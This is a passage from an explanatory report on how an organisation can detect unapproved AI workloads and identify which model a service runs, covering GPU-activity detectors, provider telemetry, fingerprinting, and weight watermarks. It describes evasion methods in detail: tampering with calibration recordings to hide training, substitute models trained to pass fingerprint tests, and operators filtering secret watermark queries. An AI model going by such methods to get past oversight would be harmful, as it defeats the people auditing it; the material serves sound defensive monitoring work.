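The detector depends heavily on two sets of recordings of approved work, one to train it to recognise that work and another to set the alarm level. Kimpson tested the detector with incomplete sets.

| Recordings used | Hidden training episodes | Alarms during approved work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Generating answers only, in both sets | Most began while an alarm was already on | Almost constant when the GPU was idle |
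| Generating answers in both sets, idle only in the set for the alarm level | All 188 missed | None |

The problem in the middle row is a nuisance, but somebody would notice and fix it. In the last row, the detector scored the idle recordings as so unusual that they raised the alarm level above the score for training. Training would then not set off the alarm, and nobody would know that anything was wrong. Deliberate tampering can also hide training. Adding 18 short recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm level hid one kind of training completely. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly running known training jobs to check that the alarm goes off. Those jobs should resemble the approved work as closely as a hidden job might, because an obvious job can still trigger an alarm that no longer catches subtler ones.

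There were no false alarms while the GPU generated answers, but this result covers less than half an hour, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. When the method relied on recordings from a single session, it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

This detector comes closest to what a register needs, because it also flags unapproved work that has nothing to do with AI. But all the AI jobs in the experiment used one small model with 168 million weights, so it doesn't show whether the detector would detect the change if the insurer's engineers replaced Heron with another model of the same size that answered the same sort of questions.

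### What a cloud provider can see

When the insurer rents GPUs, the provider also has information about their use. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could help regulators by keeping records of large AI projects. A provider has at least the customer's billing details and can get basic technical data on how the hardware is used. They thought this would probably be enough to distinguish some kinds of work, such as large-scale training and inference, and to estimate how much computing a job had used. Rahman and Tajdari's results support the claim that kinds of work can be distinguished, at least when the customer isn't trying to hide anything.

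A provider can't normally tell what data a customer used for training or whether they ran a particular safety test, because that would require access to the customer's code and data. In the pricing analyst's case, Google might be able to infer that the GPUs were serving a model, but not that the model was Heron or that colleagues were asking it about health policies.

The analyst would find the provider's readings harder to forge than those the insurer collects, because a customer controls the software on the rented machine but not the provider's systems underneath. If staff split work among several providers, though, each one sees only its own part, and the insurer has to add up the bills.

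### Fleet monitoring from GPU makers

NVIDIA has long offered Data Center GPU Manager, software that collects detailed readings from each machine and supplied the Perlmutter data. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional service to show performance, temperature and power use across a whole fleet. It launched in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it is free for customers with NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs.

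A small program on each machine sends readings to the service, which lists the hardware, runs health checks and raises alerts. According to NVIDIA, the service can also check the GPUs' integrity through attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded. TechSpot adds that the service compares driver versions and settings across servers. These features would give the insurer's group most of the measurements it needs to compare with the jobs on record.

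The list covers only hardware, so the group still has to connect each GPU to an approved model. NVIDIA handles job scheduling in a separate product, Base Command, and many clusters use Slurm or Kubernetes instead. Since the monitoring is optional, the list won't include a machine that nobody enrolled. The group should check the list against its purchase records and cloud bills before using it as the total, because a missing eight-GPU machine would remove 192 GPU-hours a day from both sides of the comparison, and the two totals would still match.

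## Working out which model a service is running

Suppose a scan of the insurer's network finds a service on one of the pricing team's machines. The scanner requests a list of models and gets back one name, heron-70b. That name is on the register, but whoever started the service could have entered any name. Names can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from one-word answers, notes that resellers' catalogues routinely list the same weights under several names, such as a dated version and a "latest" version.

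If the insurer can read the weights file, it can first check the file's hash against the register. If the hash isn't there, the insurer has to look for a fingerprint, a trait in a model's weights or answers that identifies the model. It can compare the weights with those of known models, or compare the models' activations, the numbers their layers produce while processing text. If the insurer can only send questions, as with the lawyers' outside provider, it has to rely on the answers.

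A model's weights are usually better evidence of its identity than its answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which methods that read the weights were almost always right, and more reliable than methods that only asked questions. But the weights on disk may not be the ones loaded in memory, whereas the answers come from whatever is running. The insurer should therefore check both for services on its own machines.

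### Comparing weights

Training starts from random weights, and traces of them remain even after a great deal of later training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses those traces to test whether two models have a common origin.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. Similar units in two separately trained models would therefore be in the same position only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts units without moving them, so unit 500 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 500 of the original.

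The test has five steps.

1. Take the same layer from both models and calculate how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how well the pairs keep the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, *r*.
4. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well.
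5. Combine the p-values from all the layers using Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms so that modest evidence from many layers can become strong evidence.

The formula in the third step is

*r* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² ÷ (*h* × (*h*² − 1))

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between the positions of the two units in a pair. Suppose a layer has only five units. The first three pair with their counterparts, but the fourth pairs with the fifth and the fifth with the fourth. The sum of *d*² is then 2, and *r* is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated models give something close to zero.

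Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B. Comparing the models' predictions of the next word was much less reliable. By that measure, two unrelated models looked more like Llama 2 than CodeLlama did, even though CodeLlama was derived from Llama 2.

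The programmer's compressed copy of Heron 70B also keeps its units in order, so this test should link it to the original even though their hashes differ.

### Rearranged, rebuilt and distilled models

Someone can disguise a model by rearranging its weights without changing its answers, which defeats the simple version of the test. Zhu and colleagues also built a more robust version. It pairs the two models' units twice, using two sets of activations that any such rearrangement should reorder in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. The investigator has to run both models on the same text, but the models can have different designs. The test traced the layers of Llama 3.2 3B back to particular layers of the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

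The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights and compared them at four points in training. One of the more robust test's four p-values was 0.027, which would wrongly count as a match at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Related pairs gave p-values hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller, so the insurer can use a far stricter threshold and miss almost no related pairs.

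Other activation comparisons can fail to detect that a model was rebuilt from another. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR 10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48. A standard measure of activation similarity missed the connection, but the paper's own method found it.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses only the weights, so the investigator doesn't have to run the model. The method takes one type of weight matrix from each layer, calculates its singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and summarises them in a short fingerprint for the whole model. Reordering the rows of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so this kind of fingerprint should still work after a simple rearrangement.

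Distillation is a harder problem because the developer trains a new model on the original's answers, so the new model inherits none of the original's weights. Zhu and colleagues deliberately treat the two models as unrelated. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that weight-based fingerprints are typically weak against distillation and merging, which blends the weights of several models. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares outputs, so it can be used on models that share no weights.

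How much this matters depends on why the insurer is looking. If it wants to find unapproved models, a distilled model is a new model that needs its own entry in the inventory. If it suspects that somebody copied a model it paid to train, comparing weights could miss a copy made by distillation.

### Comparing answers

A service's answers depend on more than its model. Most services add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that users don't see. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. The claims version of Heron could therefore sound quite different from the programmers' version.

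Suppose the insurer wants to know which model an outside supplier's claims chatbot uses. The method in *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) starts from the chatbot's answers.

1. A separate language model writes a question on the chatbot's subject, such as how to settle a water-damage claim when two policies overlap. The question should require some reasoning but leave little room for variety. A request for a poem would get a different answer each time, while a simple factual question would get much the same answer from every model.
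2. The investigator puts the question to the chatbot and to each candidate model, and compares the answers.
3. Each candidate gets the opening of the chatbot's answer and continues it. The investigator repeats this from three points in the answer and keeps the two continuations closest to what the chatbot wrote.
4. The investigator asks the chatbot a follow-up question, gives each candidate the conversation so far with the same question, and compares the answers again.

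Each comparison gets a score:

similarity = 0.5 × closeness in meaning + 0.5 × phrase overlap

To measure closeness in meaning, the investigator uses another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. Phrase overlap is the number of short word sequences that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. If two answers contain 120 different sequences between them and share 30, their overlap is 0.25. The investigator picks the candidate with the highest average over the four comparisons.

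The third step relies on a model's writing being more predictable to that model than to others. Li and colleagues tested this with four models, and each generally assigned a higher probability to its own answers than the other three did.

The main experiment tested AdaptPrint on 216 services, made by combining each of 12 models with each of 18 system prompts. AdaptPrint had to identify the model behind each service from a list of 27 candidates. With three opening questions, its first choice was right 80.6 per cent of the time, and the right model was among its top five 92.1 per cent of the time. With one opening question, its first choice was right 56 to 66 per cent of the time.

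The researchers compared AdaptPrint with three other methods. LLMmap sends the service eight fixed questions and looks for the closest match in a library of reference answers. Model Equality Testing (MET) checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Shao and colleagues propose the third method, ZeroPrint.

| Method | First choice right, 27 candidates | First choice right, 12 candidates and wider reference data |
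|---|---|---|
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| MET | 7.5% | 4.2% |

For the last column, the other three methods could use reference answers collected under many system prompts. ZeroPrint and LLMmap did much better with them, though the shorter list of candidates also helped. The comparison is slightly unfair to MET, which is designed to give a yes or no about one model and often gave several candidates the same score. AdaptPrint's developers also ran the comparison themselves. Still, the results suggest that hidden system prompts cause many of the errors. For services on its own machines, the insurer can read the system prompt and use it when collecting reference answers.

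AdaptPrint is also cheap and inconspicuous. With three opening questions, it sends the service only six messages, and the whole comparison costs about four US cents. None of its 48 test questions set off a filter that detects attempts to get round a model's safety rules, but four of LLMmap's eight questions did, so a well-protected service might refuse to answer those four.

Fine-tuning makes identification harder. AdaptPrint ranked the parent model first in eight of 12 trials with two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. AdaptPrint also works less well if a service sends different questions to different models. It often misidentified MiMo-V2.5 because that model's long answers reduce the phrase overlap. A different measure of overlap corrected many of these errors, but using it for every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4 per cent.

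As with the classifiers of GPU activity, an unapproved model may not be among the candidates, and a method that always picks the closest one will then misidentify it. Li and colleagues suggest rejecting a match if the top two scores are too close together. Requiring a wider gap rejects more unknown models but also more correct matches.

### Estimating gradients from questions

ZeroPrint tries to recover information that is missing from ordinary answers. In a simplified unit of a model, a weight *W* multiplies the input *x*, and the result passes through a curved function *f*:

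*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *k*)

The curve *f* can map quite different weights to similar outputs. The gradient, which is how fast the output changes with the input, is *W* × *f*′(*Wx* + *k*), so *W* remains as a factor. Shao and colleagues compare the two using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation could determine an unknown number. They calculate that the gradient carries more than four times as much information about *W* as the output. This result is for one unit and uses an approximation, so it doesn't prove that the same holds for a complete model.

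Someone outside the service can't measure gradients directly. ZeroPrint estimates them by replacing words in a question with others of similar meaning and measuring how much the answer's meaning changes. It uses many such measurements to estimate a Jacobian matrix, a table of how much each feature of the answer changes with each feature of the question. The investigator then compares this matrix with a known model's. Shao and colleagues report that ZeroPrint beat earlier query-based methods on a standard benchmark. It came second to AdaptPrint in the table above.

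### A shortcut that failed on new models

Token counts are an even easier clue to collect, because many services report how many tokens each question contained. Two models that split text in the same way should produce the same counts, apart from a fixed difference for hidden instructions. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether matching counts could show that two services run models from the same family.

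Chen sent 30 texts to both services in each pair. Each pair's score was the share of texts that had the most common difference between the two services' counts. A pass mark of 0.725, chosen using 12 pairs, sorted all 12 correctly. Chen then tried the same pass mark on 12 new pairs, but rate limits, account restrictions and missing counts left only six usable. The test correctly classified two of the four same-family pairs and both unrelated pairs.

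Six pairs are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show how misleading a perfect score can be when the same models are used to set the pass mark and to test it. The insurer should set its own pass mark, then test it on services that weren't used to set it. It should also follow Chen in recording a failed measurement as "no result", because a service that refuses to answer may still be running the approved model.

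### Same weights, different settings

AdaptPrint should name Heron 70B whatever the system prompt, which is what the insurer wants when looking for a copied model. But the risk team approved Heron with particular instructions, and AdaptPrint should still give the same name if someone removes them. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) aims to recognise a configuration, meaning the exact weights together with the system prompt, the temperature and any compression.

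FLIPS repeatedly prompts a model to write a random sequence using only two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at this. For most pairs of words, the model gave one word at least twice the probability of the other in more than three-quarters of positions, and the resulting patterns vary with the configuration. FLIPS converts each sequence to zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics, 31 of them from a NIST test suite for random-number generators. A classifier then picks the configuration that best fits these statistics.

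The researchers tested FLIPS on 237 configurations they made from 25 open models. It identified the right configuration 77 per cent of the time from 32 requests and 60 per cent from eight, while a version of LLMmap adapted to the task never did better than 33 per cent. FLIPS rarely got the underlying model wrong. It mostly confused different system prompts or levels of compression for the same model. About 75 per cent of the time, it recognised versions with their safety refusals removed.

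FLIPS did far worse with configurations missing from its reference set. When the researchers left out 10 per cent of them, FLIPS flagged 41 per cent of the missing ones as new, and only 23 per cent of its flags were right. This is a problem for the insurer, because an employee who changes a system prompt will probably write one that nobody has recorded. In about nine out of ten cases, though, the known configuration that FLIPS ranked closest differed from the actual one in only one setting, so the result could still help an investigator.

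FLIPS also relies on the operator being honest, because an operator who recognises the requests could treat them differently from normal traffic. Richardeau and colleagues compare FLIPS to a licence plate, which a criminal can forge but which still identifies most cars. It is best suited to checking whether a cooperative outside supplier has changed something since the insurer approved its service. On its own machines, the insurer could more easily read the settings.

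### What three resellers were selling

The resellers that Zhang and colleagues traced through researchers' code had more reason to be dishonest. From September to December 2025, the team compared eight models from each of three resellers with the official services.

LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one the reseller named. Three more matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones. Four of the 11 mismatched endpoints most resembled another developer's model, including two sold as GPT-5 that looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other seven looked like a different version or size from the same developer, and in a few cases the match was newer or larger than the model the customer had paid for.

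To check their methods, the researchers set up three honest endpoints and three that secretly ran another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. For MET the figures were 4.67 and 18.67 per cent. At LLMmap's rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't plausibly explain 11 mismatches. But the check covered only three kinds of substitution. LLMmap was right 96 per cent of the time in this check but only 36.6 per cent of the time in the AdaptPrint experiment, which used unfamiliar system prompts and 27 candidate models.

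The insurer shouldn't rely too heavily on the name of the closest match either. On a hard mathematics test, the two supposed GLM-4-9B endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model that small could hardly do so well. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, scored 3.33 per cent on the same test. Either the resellers were using a stronger substitute that wasn't on LLMmap's list, or the fingerprint was wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence, not as proof.

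A service can also perform badly when it runs the right model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap identity check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent there, compared with 83.82 per cent on the official service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had limited how much the model could reason before answering, to save money. An insurer that checked only which model was running would have missed a change that could affect its customers. Higher prices did not guarantee better service either.

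### Five copies among 2,000 services

Problems were easy to find among the resellers because so many of their endpoints had them, whereas most organisations are looking for something much rarer.

Suppose the insurer's parent group has 2,000 services that answer in text, and five of them are unauthorised copies of a model it trained itself. A test with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will flag, on average, 4.75 of the copies and about 20 of the other 1,995 services. Only 19 per cent of the alarms are correct, even though the test makes few mistakes.

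If the group investigates only when a second, equally accurate and independent test also raises an alarm, the chance of flagging an innocent service falls to 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. That gives 0.2 false alarms across the group. Recall drops to about 90 per cent, since both tests have to detect the copy, but 96 per cent of the alarms are now correct.

| | One test | Two independent tests | Two tests that share a fifth of their false alarms |
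|---|---|---|---|
| Copies flagged | 4.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Innocent services flagged | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 19% | 96% | 53% |

The last column is closer to what the group should expect, because real tests often make mistakes for the same reasons. Two query-based tests depend on the service's answers, so an unusual system prompt can mislead both. They may also use the same list of reference models, in which case neither can recognise a model missing from it. If the second test repeats just one in five of the first test's false alarms, barely half of the alarms are right.

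The reseller audit shows how hard it is to judge from results alone whether two tests are independent. In the researchers' summary, LLMmap and MET both flagged 13 of the 24 endpoints and both passed eight, so they disagreed on only three. They may have agreed because both were right or because the same change in settings affected both, and nobody can tell which without knowing what the resellers were running.

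The group can improve its chances by using different kinds of evidence. It could run a query-based test on all 2,000 services, which would cost about $90 at AdaptPrint's price, and then compare weights for the 25 or so that the test flags. The weight comparison should rule out false alarms caused by unusual system prompts. The group can't inspect the weights of an outside service, so a contract or invoice from the upstream provider would be better supporting evidence than more queries.

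### When one model imitates another

Fingerprinting gets even harder if someone trains a model to pass the test. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied a provider that sells access to a strong model but runs a weaker, cheaper one altered to resemble it. They assumed the provider knows how the customer's test works and what sort of questions it uses, but not the exact questions.

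The table shows how often the imitations passed three tests. The middle test is a classifier trained to tell two models apart by their writing style. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Imitation | Passed LLMmap | Passed style classifier | Passed MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 95% | 59% | 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 76% | 71% | 40% |
| Phi-3 3.8B as Phi-3 14B | 80% | 64% | 60% |
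| Gemma 1.1 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% | 95% | 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 6% | 97% | 7% |

Before the alterations, the three weak models in the top rows passed LLMmap between 4 and 12 per cent of the time. The Gemma imitation passed more often than the real Gemma 7B, which passed 92 per cent of the time. Imitations of a model from another family almost always failed LLMmap but nearly always passed the style classifier, so the best test depends on which substitution the insurer is worried about.

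These are the best results from several versions of each imitation. Using more than one test didn't solve the problem, because an imitation designed to pass all three still passed LLMmap 77 to 86 per cent of the time and the style classifier 51 to 58 per cent. The calculation for two independent tests doesn't apply here, since it assumes that errors are accidental and one person is causing the errors in both.

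The most practical remedy in the study is to ask for more answers. The MET results in the table used only ten per check, but with 1,000, MET rejected every imitation. Zhang, Li and Wang also show mathematically that a small model with limited alterations can't imitate a much larger one on every possible question. A narrow set of questions and a weak classifier make imitation easier, so more varied questions and stronger classifiers should help. AdaptPrint writes new questions for each service, which may make it harder to fool, but the study didn't include it.

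They consider 1,000 answers too expensive for frequent checks. The insurer can't save money by running the longer test only on services that fail a cheaper test, because a good imitation passes the cheaper test. It could instead run the longer test on its most sensitive services and a random sample of the rest.

Imitations also stay about as weak as before. On a set of school mathematics problems, the imitation of Gemma 7B got 9 per cent and the real model got 50 per cent. A test of ability would easily separate those two, but it would be less help with Phi-3, where the imitation got 78 per cent and the real model got 86 per cent.

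The insurer can check memory use on its own machines. A service labelled as Heron that uses only 14 gigabytes of GPU memory, too little even for the compressed version, is running a different model, however convincing its answers are.

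## Marking weights so that copies can be recognised

Fingerprints depend on traits a model happens to have. An organisation that trains its own model can also add a watermark, a mark it deliberately puts into the weights or trained behaviour, and keep the means of reading it secret. A hash or signature stops matching once the file changes, but a good watermark survives ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and compression.

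Marking methods fall into two main families. In one, the owner uses a secret key to read a string of bits from the weights. In the other, the owner trains the model to give set answers to secret questions. Either could help the insurer's parent group find copies of the model it trained itself.

### Reading bits with a secret key

The first family goes back to Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. Their method reads each bit of the mark from the weights of one layer:

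bit *j* = 1 if Σ *X*<sub>ji</sub> × *w*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the layer's *i*th weight, after averaging so that the order of the layer's units doesn't matter. The secret key *X* is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each weight by the matching number in that bit's row, adds the results and checks the sign. With weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 and a key row of 1, −1 and 2, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is positive, so the bit is 1.

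An unmarked model gives a random string. To make the model give the right one, the owner adds a second term to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the task + 0.01 × error in the mark

A large network has many sets of weights that do its task about equally well, so training can settle on one that also contains the mark. Uchida and colleagues trained a 256-bit mark into a small image-recognition network. The marked network misclassified 7.97 per cent of the test images, against 8.04 per cent for the unmarked one. Adding the mark after training, by editing the weights directly, reduced accuracy more.

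More recent versions work on language models. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the key to activations from the middle of the model. It uses directions in those activations that compression barely changes and that matter to the model's performance, so erasing the mark should also damage the model. To read this mark, the owner has to run the suspect model on a secret set of texts, whereas the 2017 method needs only one layer from the model file.

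### The chance of a false match

*SEAL* (2025), another watermark for language models, uses 64 bits by default. An unrelated model matches all 64 with a probability of 2<sup>−64</sup>, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. But an altered copy may have a few wrong bits, so the group might accept any model that matches at least 56 bits. About 5.13 billion of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible strings pass that test, so the probability of a false match is about 2.8 in 10 billion.

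If the group checked 2,000 unrelated services this way, the chance of any false match would be about 1 in 1.8 million, whereas the fingerprint test would produce about 20 false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the bits from an unmarked model behave like independent, fair coin tosses. If the 64 bits tended to change together in groups of four, they would be equivalent to only 16 tosses, and the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 65,536. The assumption is safe for a random key of the 2017 kind, because each row is equally likely to give a positive or a negative total whatever the weights are.

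A matching mark is reliable evidence of copying only if the owner chose the key before seeing the suspect model. A layer has far more weights than the mark has bits, so a dishonest owner could easily work out a key that extracts the right mark from a competitor's model. The owner should record a dated hash of the key and mark with somebody outside the company before handing out any copies.

Marks in activations need more caution. Ding and colleagues score a model by adding up how strongly its activations point in the marked direction, and assume that scores for unmarked models follow a bell curve centred on zero. Four of their five unmarked models scored between −0.22 and 0.47, but the fifth, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 1.37. A marked DeepSeek model scored only 0.66 after light fine-tuning, so no single threshold would have classified both correctly. The group should test its key on many unmarked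 models before relying on a formula based on the bell-curve assumption.

### Secret questions with set answers

The second family can work on a service that returns only text. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme, *EditMF*, in which the owner invents a novelist, a novel and its main character, and edits these fictitious facts into the model. The owner can later ask a suspect service who the novel's main character is. An unmarked model may refuse to answer or make up a name, but it will hardly ever give the right one. Other schemes pair an uncommon question with a random word.

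Most of these schemes make the model memorise an odd answer, and further training can easily overwrite it. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) has the model memorise ordinary texts instead.

1. The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 texts, such as news stories, and trains a reference model on 1,000 similar ones.
2. To check a suspect, the owner makes slightly altered versions of each of the 100 texts by replacing some of the words.
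3. The owner compares the probabilities that the suspect assigns to the original and to the altered versions. A model that has memorised the original strongly prefers it.
4. The owner subtracts the reference model's preference, because some phrases are likely under any model.

With false alarms limited to 5 per cent for each text, the method recognised 97 to 100 per cent of the texts in unaltered copies. The fourth step matters a lot. In one model that had been fine-tuned further, the method recognised 76 to 79 per cent of the texts with the reference model and only 12 to 16 per cent without it.

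The group could use this method only on systems that return probabilities. Some commercial services do, but a customer chatbot usually returns only text.

| Mark | What the owner needs from the suspect | What the owner must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in the weights | One layer of the weights | Key and mark |
| Bits in the activations | All the weights, and hardware to run them | Key, mark and secret texts |
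| Set answers | Permission to send questions | Questions and answers |
| Memorised texts | The probability of each word in the owner's texts | Texts and reference model |

### A different mark in each copy

Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. Everyone knew the model was Meta's, so a mark identifying its owner would have been little help. To find out which researcher's copy had leaked, Meta would have needed a different mark in each copy. Uchida and colleagues suggested this in 2017, but fine-tuning a separate model for every recipient is expensive.

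*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a method, PPMoE, that avoids most of that work. It is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Each recipient gets a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The owner trains 64 small sets of weight changes once, one for each value at each position, and adds the 16 sets that match a recipient's code to that recipient's copy.

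To read a symbol, the owner puts a secret trigger in front of a prompt and observes which expert the router chooses. The owner can also subtract the original weights from the suspect's and see which 16 sets remain. In tests on unaltered copies with up to 10,000 recipients, both methods identified the right recipient every time. Using only text answers and 128 queries per copy, the researchers recovered 234 of 240 codes in full.

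The marked models kept 96.9 per cent of the originals' accuracy on average, a loss Liu and colleagues describe as negligible, but one model's score on a programming test fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent. An organisation should test each marked version on its own tasks before approving it.

Marking each copy differently also requires careful records. If the group sends its model to ten subsidiaries, it has to record the code, recipient, delivery date and file hash for each copy, because the hash will now differ between subsidiaries. If one subsidiary lends its file to another, a leak from the second will appear to come from the first. The mark can't identify the person responsible either, because everyone at a subsidiary uses the same marked file.

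The group also has to protect the original weights, the 64 sets of changes, the triggers and the list of codes. Anyone who has the original weights and the sets of changes can build a copy with any subsidiary's mark. The group itself has both, so a subsidiary could reasonably question whether the leaked copy was the one it received. A receipt for the file's hash, signed by the subsidiary on delivery, would show which marked file it had accepted.

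Several recipients may also combine their copies to obscure the marks. With 10,000 recipients and 64 sets of changes, PPMoE reliably identified every member of groups of up to five. Using 192 sets raised that limit to 20. When the evidence was ambiguous, PPMoE identified nobody, which is better than accusing an innocent customer.

### Which changes the marks survive

The programmer who compressed Heron 70B to half a byte per weight used four bits for each one. *LineageMark* (2026), which lets several contributors mark the same model in turn, recovered its marks completely at eight bits and more than 90 per cent at four. In *VertMark* (2026), four-bit compression substantially weakened the checks in several settings, though it also badly damaged the models that wrote text.

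The table gives results for four methods when the owner has the access that each one needs.

| Method and measure | Fine-tuning | Compression | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, bits read correctly | 87.5–100% | 87.5–100% | 87.5–100% |
| *LineageMark*, share of each mark recovered | 100% | 100% at 8 bits, over 90% at 4 | Lower |
| Liu and colleagues, symbols read correctly | At least 98% | 100% at 4 bits | 100% |
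| Xu and colleagues, texts recognised | 15–98% | No figure | 13–72% |

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing part of it. PPMoE's 100 per cent result comes from reading the weight changes. Reading the router's choices was less reliable, and recovered only 33 to 59 per cent of the symbols after the researchers pruned half the experts in the marked layers.

The bottom row looks worst partly because its fine-tuning test was harder. Xu and colleagues trained their marked models on between 6,000 and 52,000 examples, while Liu and colleagues used 300 training steps of two examples each. A low figure can still be good evidence of a mark. An unmarked model should trigger about five false alarms in 100 texts, and if the texts are independent, it would trigger 15 or more in only about one in 7,400 checks of 100 texts.

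Older schemes with fixed answers did worse in the same fine-tuning tests. One failed completely on all four models, and another failed on both Llama models but worked on the other two. *SAME* (2026) instead adds a private vocabulary to the model and ties it to the meanings of ordinary words. When fine-tuning shifts those meanings, the private words shift with them. The mark remained readable after several rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks.

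Merging a marked model with another dilutes the mark. EverTracer still worked when the marked model contributed only a tenth of the merged model, while one of the older schemes was already much weaker at seven-tenths. A related kind of mark puts a statistical pattern into everything the model writes. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes training such a mark on simulated merges, and reports that no earlier work had directly tried to make these marks survive merging.

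Distillation is still the hardest case. Ding and colleagues recovered between 62.5 and 100 per cent of the bits from distilled models. All their accuracy figures are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests a mark of only eight bits. If so, the lowest result is five matching bits, and an unmarked model would match at least that many by chance 36 per cent of the time. The test also kept the new model's internal activations close to the original's, and the researchers offer no guarantee for a model trained on the original's answers alone. Liu and colleagues assume that large-scale distillation is too expensive for a thief. The group therefore has no dependable way to recognise a distilled copy by its mark.

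### When the operator wants to defeat the check

All these tests involve changes that people make for ordinary reasons, or fairly general attempts to remove the mark. Nasery and colleagues studied an operator determined to avoid detection. This operator has the weights and knows how the marking scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions and has no other model of the same quality. The operator also wants the service to stay useful to paying customers.

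They tested ten schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly one to eight billion weights. Seven of the schemes plant memorised answers and one plants a statistical pattern. The other two search for questions that already produce odd answers, so they are closer to natural fingerprints.

| Scheme | How it recognises the model | Secret questions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain&Hash, FPEdit, ImF, InstrFP, MergePrint, Perinucleus | Memorised answers | 100% |
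| EditMF | Memorised invented facts | 94% |
| ProFLingo, RoFL | Questions that produce odd answers | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermark | Statistical pattern in answers on one subject | 65% |

Nine of the ten schemes failed on at least 94 per cent of their questions. The operator used three broad kinds of method: refusing suspicious questions, altering suspicious answers, and learning the statistical pattern well enough to suppress it. In most cases the service lost less than 10 per cent of its accuracy on ordinary tests.

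Even at the success rate in the last row, the owner could easily tell the altered service from an unmarked model, unless the operator works out which subject the questions have in common and blocks it. A question counted as a success if an unmarked model would have produced such a strong pattern less than 1 per cent of the time. The owner could therefore expect about 35 successes from 100 questions put to the altered service, and about one from 100 put to an unmarked model.

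Strict checks were also easier to defeat than lenient ones. Asking about EditMF's invented novels in several different ways lowered its failure rate to about 70 per cent on a Llama model. The researchers recommend that owners

- write secret questions that look like ordinary ones;
- avoid planted answers to which the model assigns unusually high probabilities;
- accept more than an exact, memorised answer;
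- make the marks independent, so that finding one doesn't help anyone find the rest.

EverTracer follows some of this advice, since its texts are ordinary news and it doesn't look for a set answer. But Nasery and colleagues didn't test it, and its developers haven't tested it against someone who tries to erase the memorised texts. Nasery and colleagues also left out reasoning models, models that use tools, and marks that the owner reads from the weights.

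The operator interfered with questions and answers but left the weights alone. So if the suspect service is on one of the group's own machines, the security team can copy the weights, load them with its own serving software and ask the questions again. The planted answers should then reappear.

### Who marks their weights

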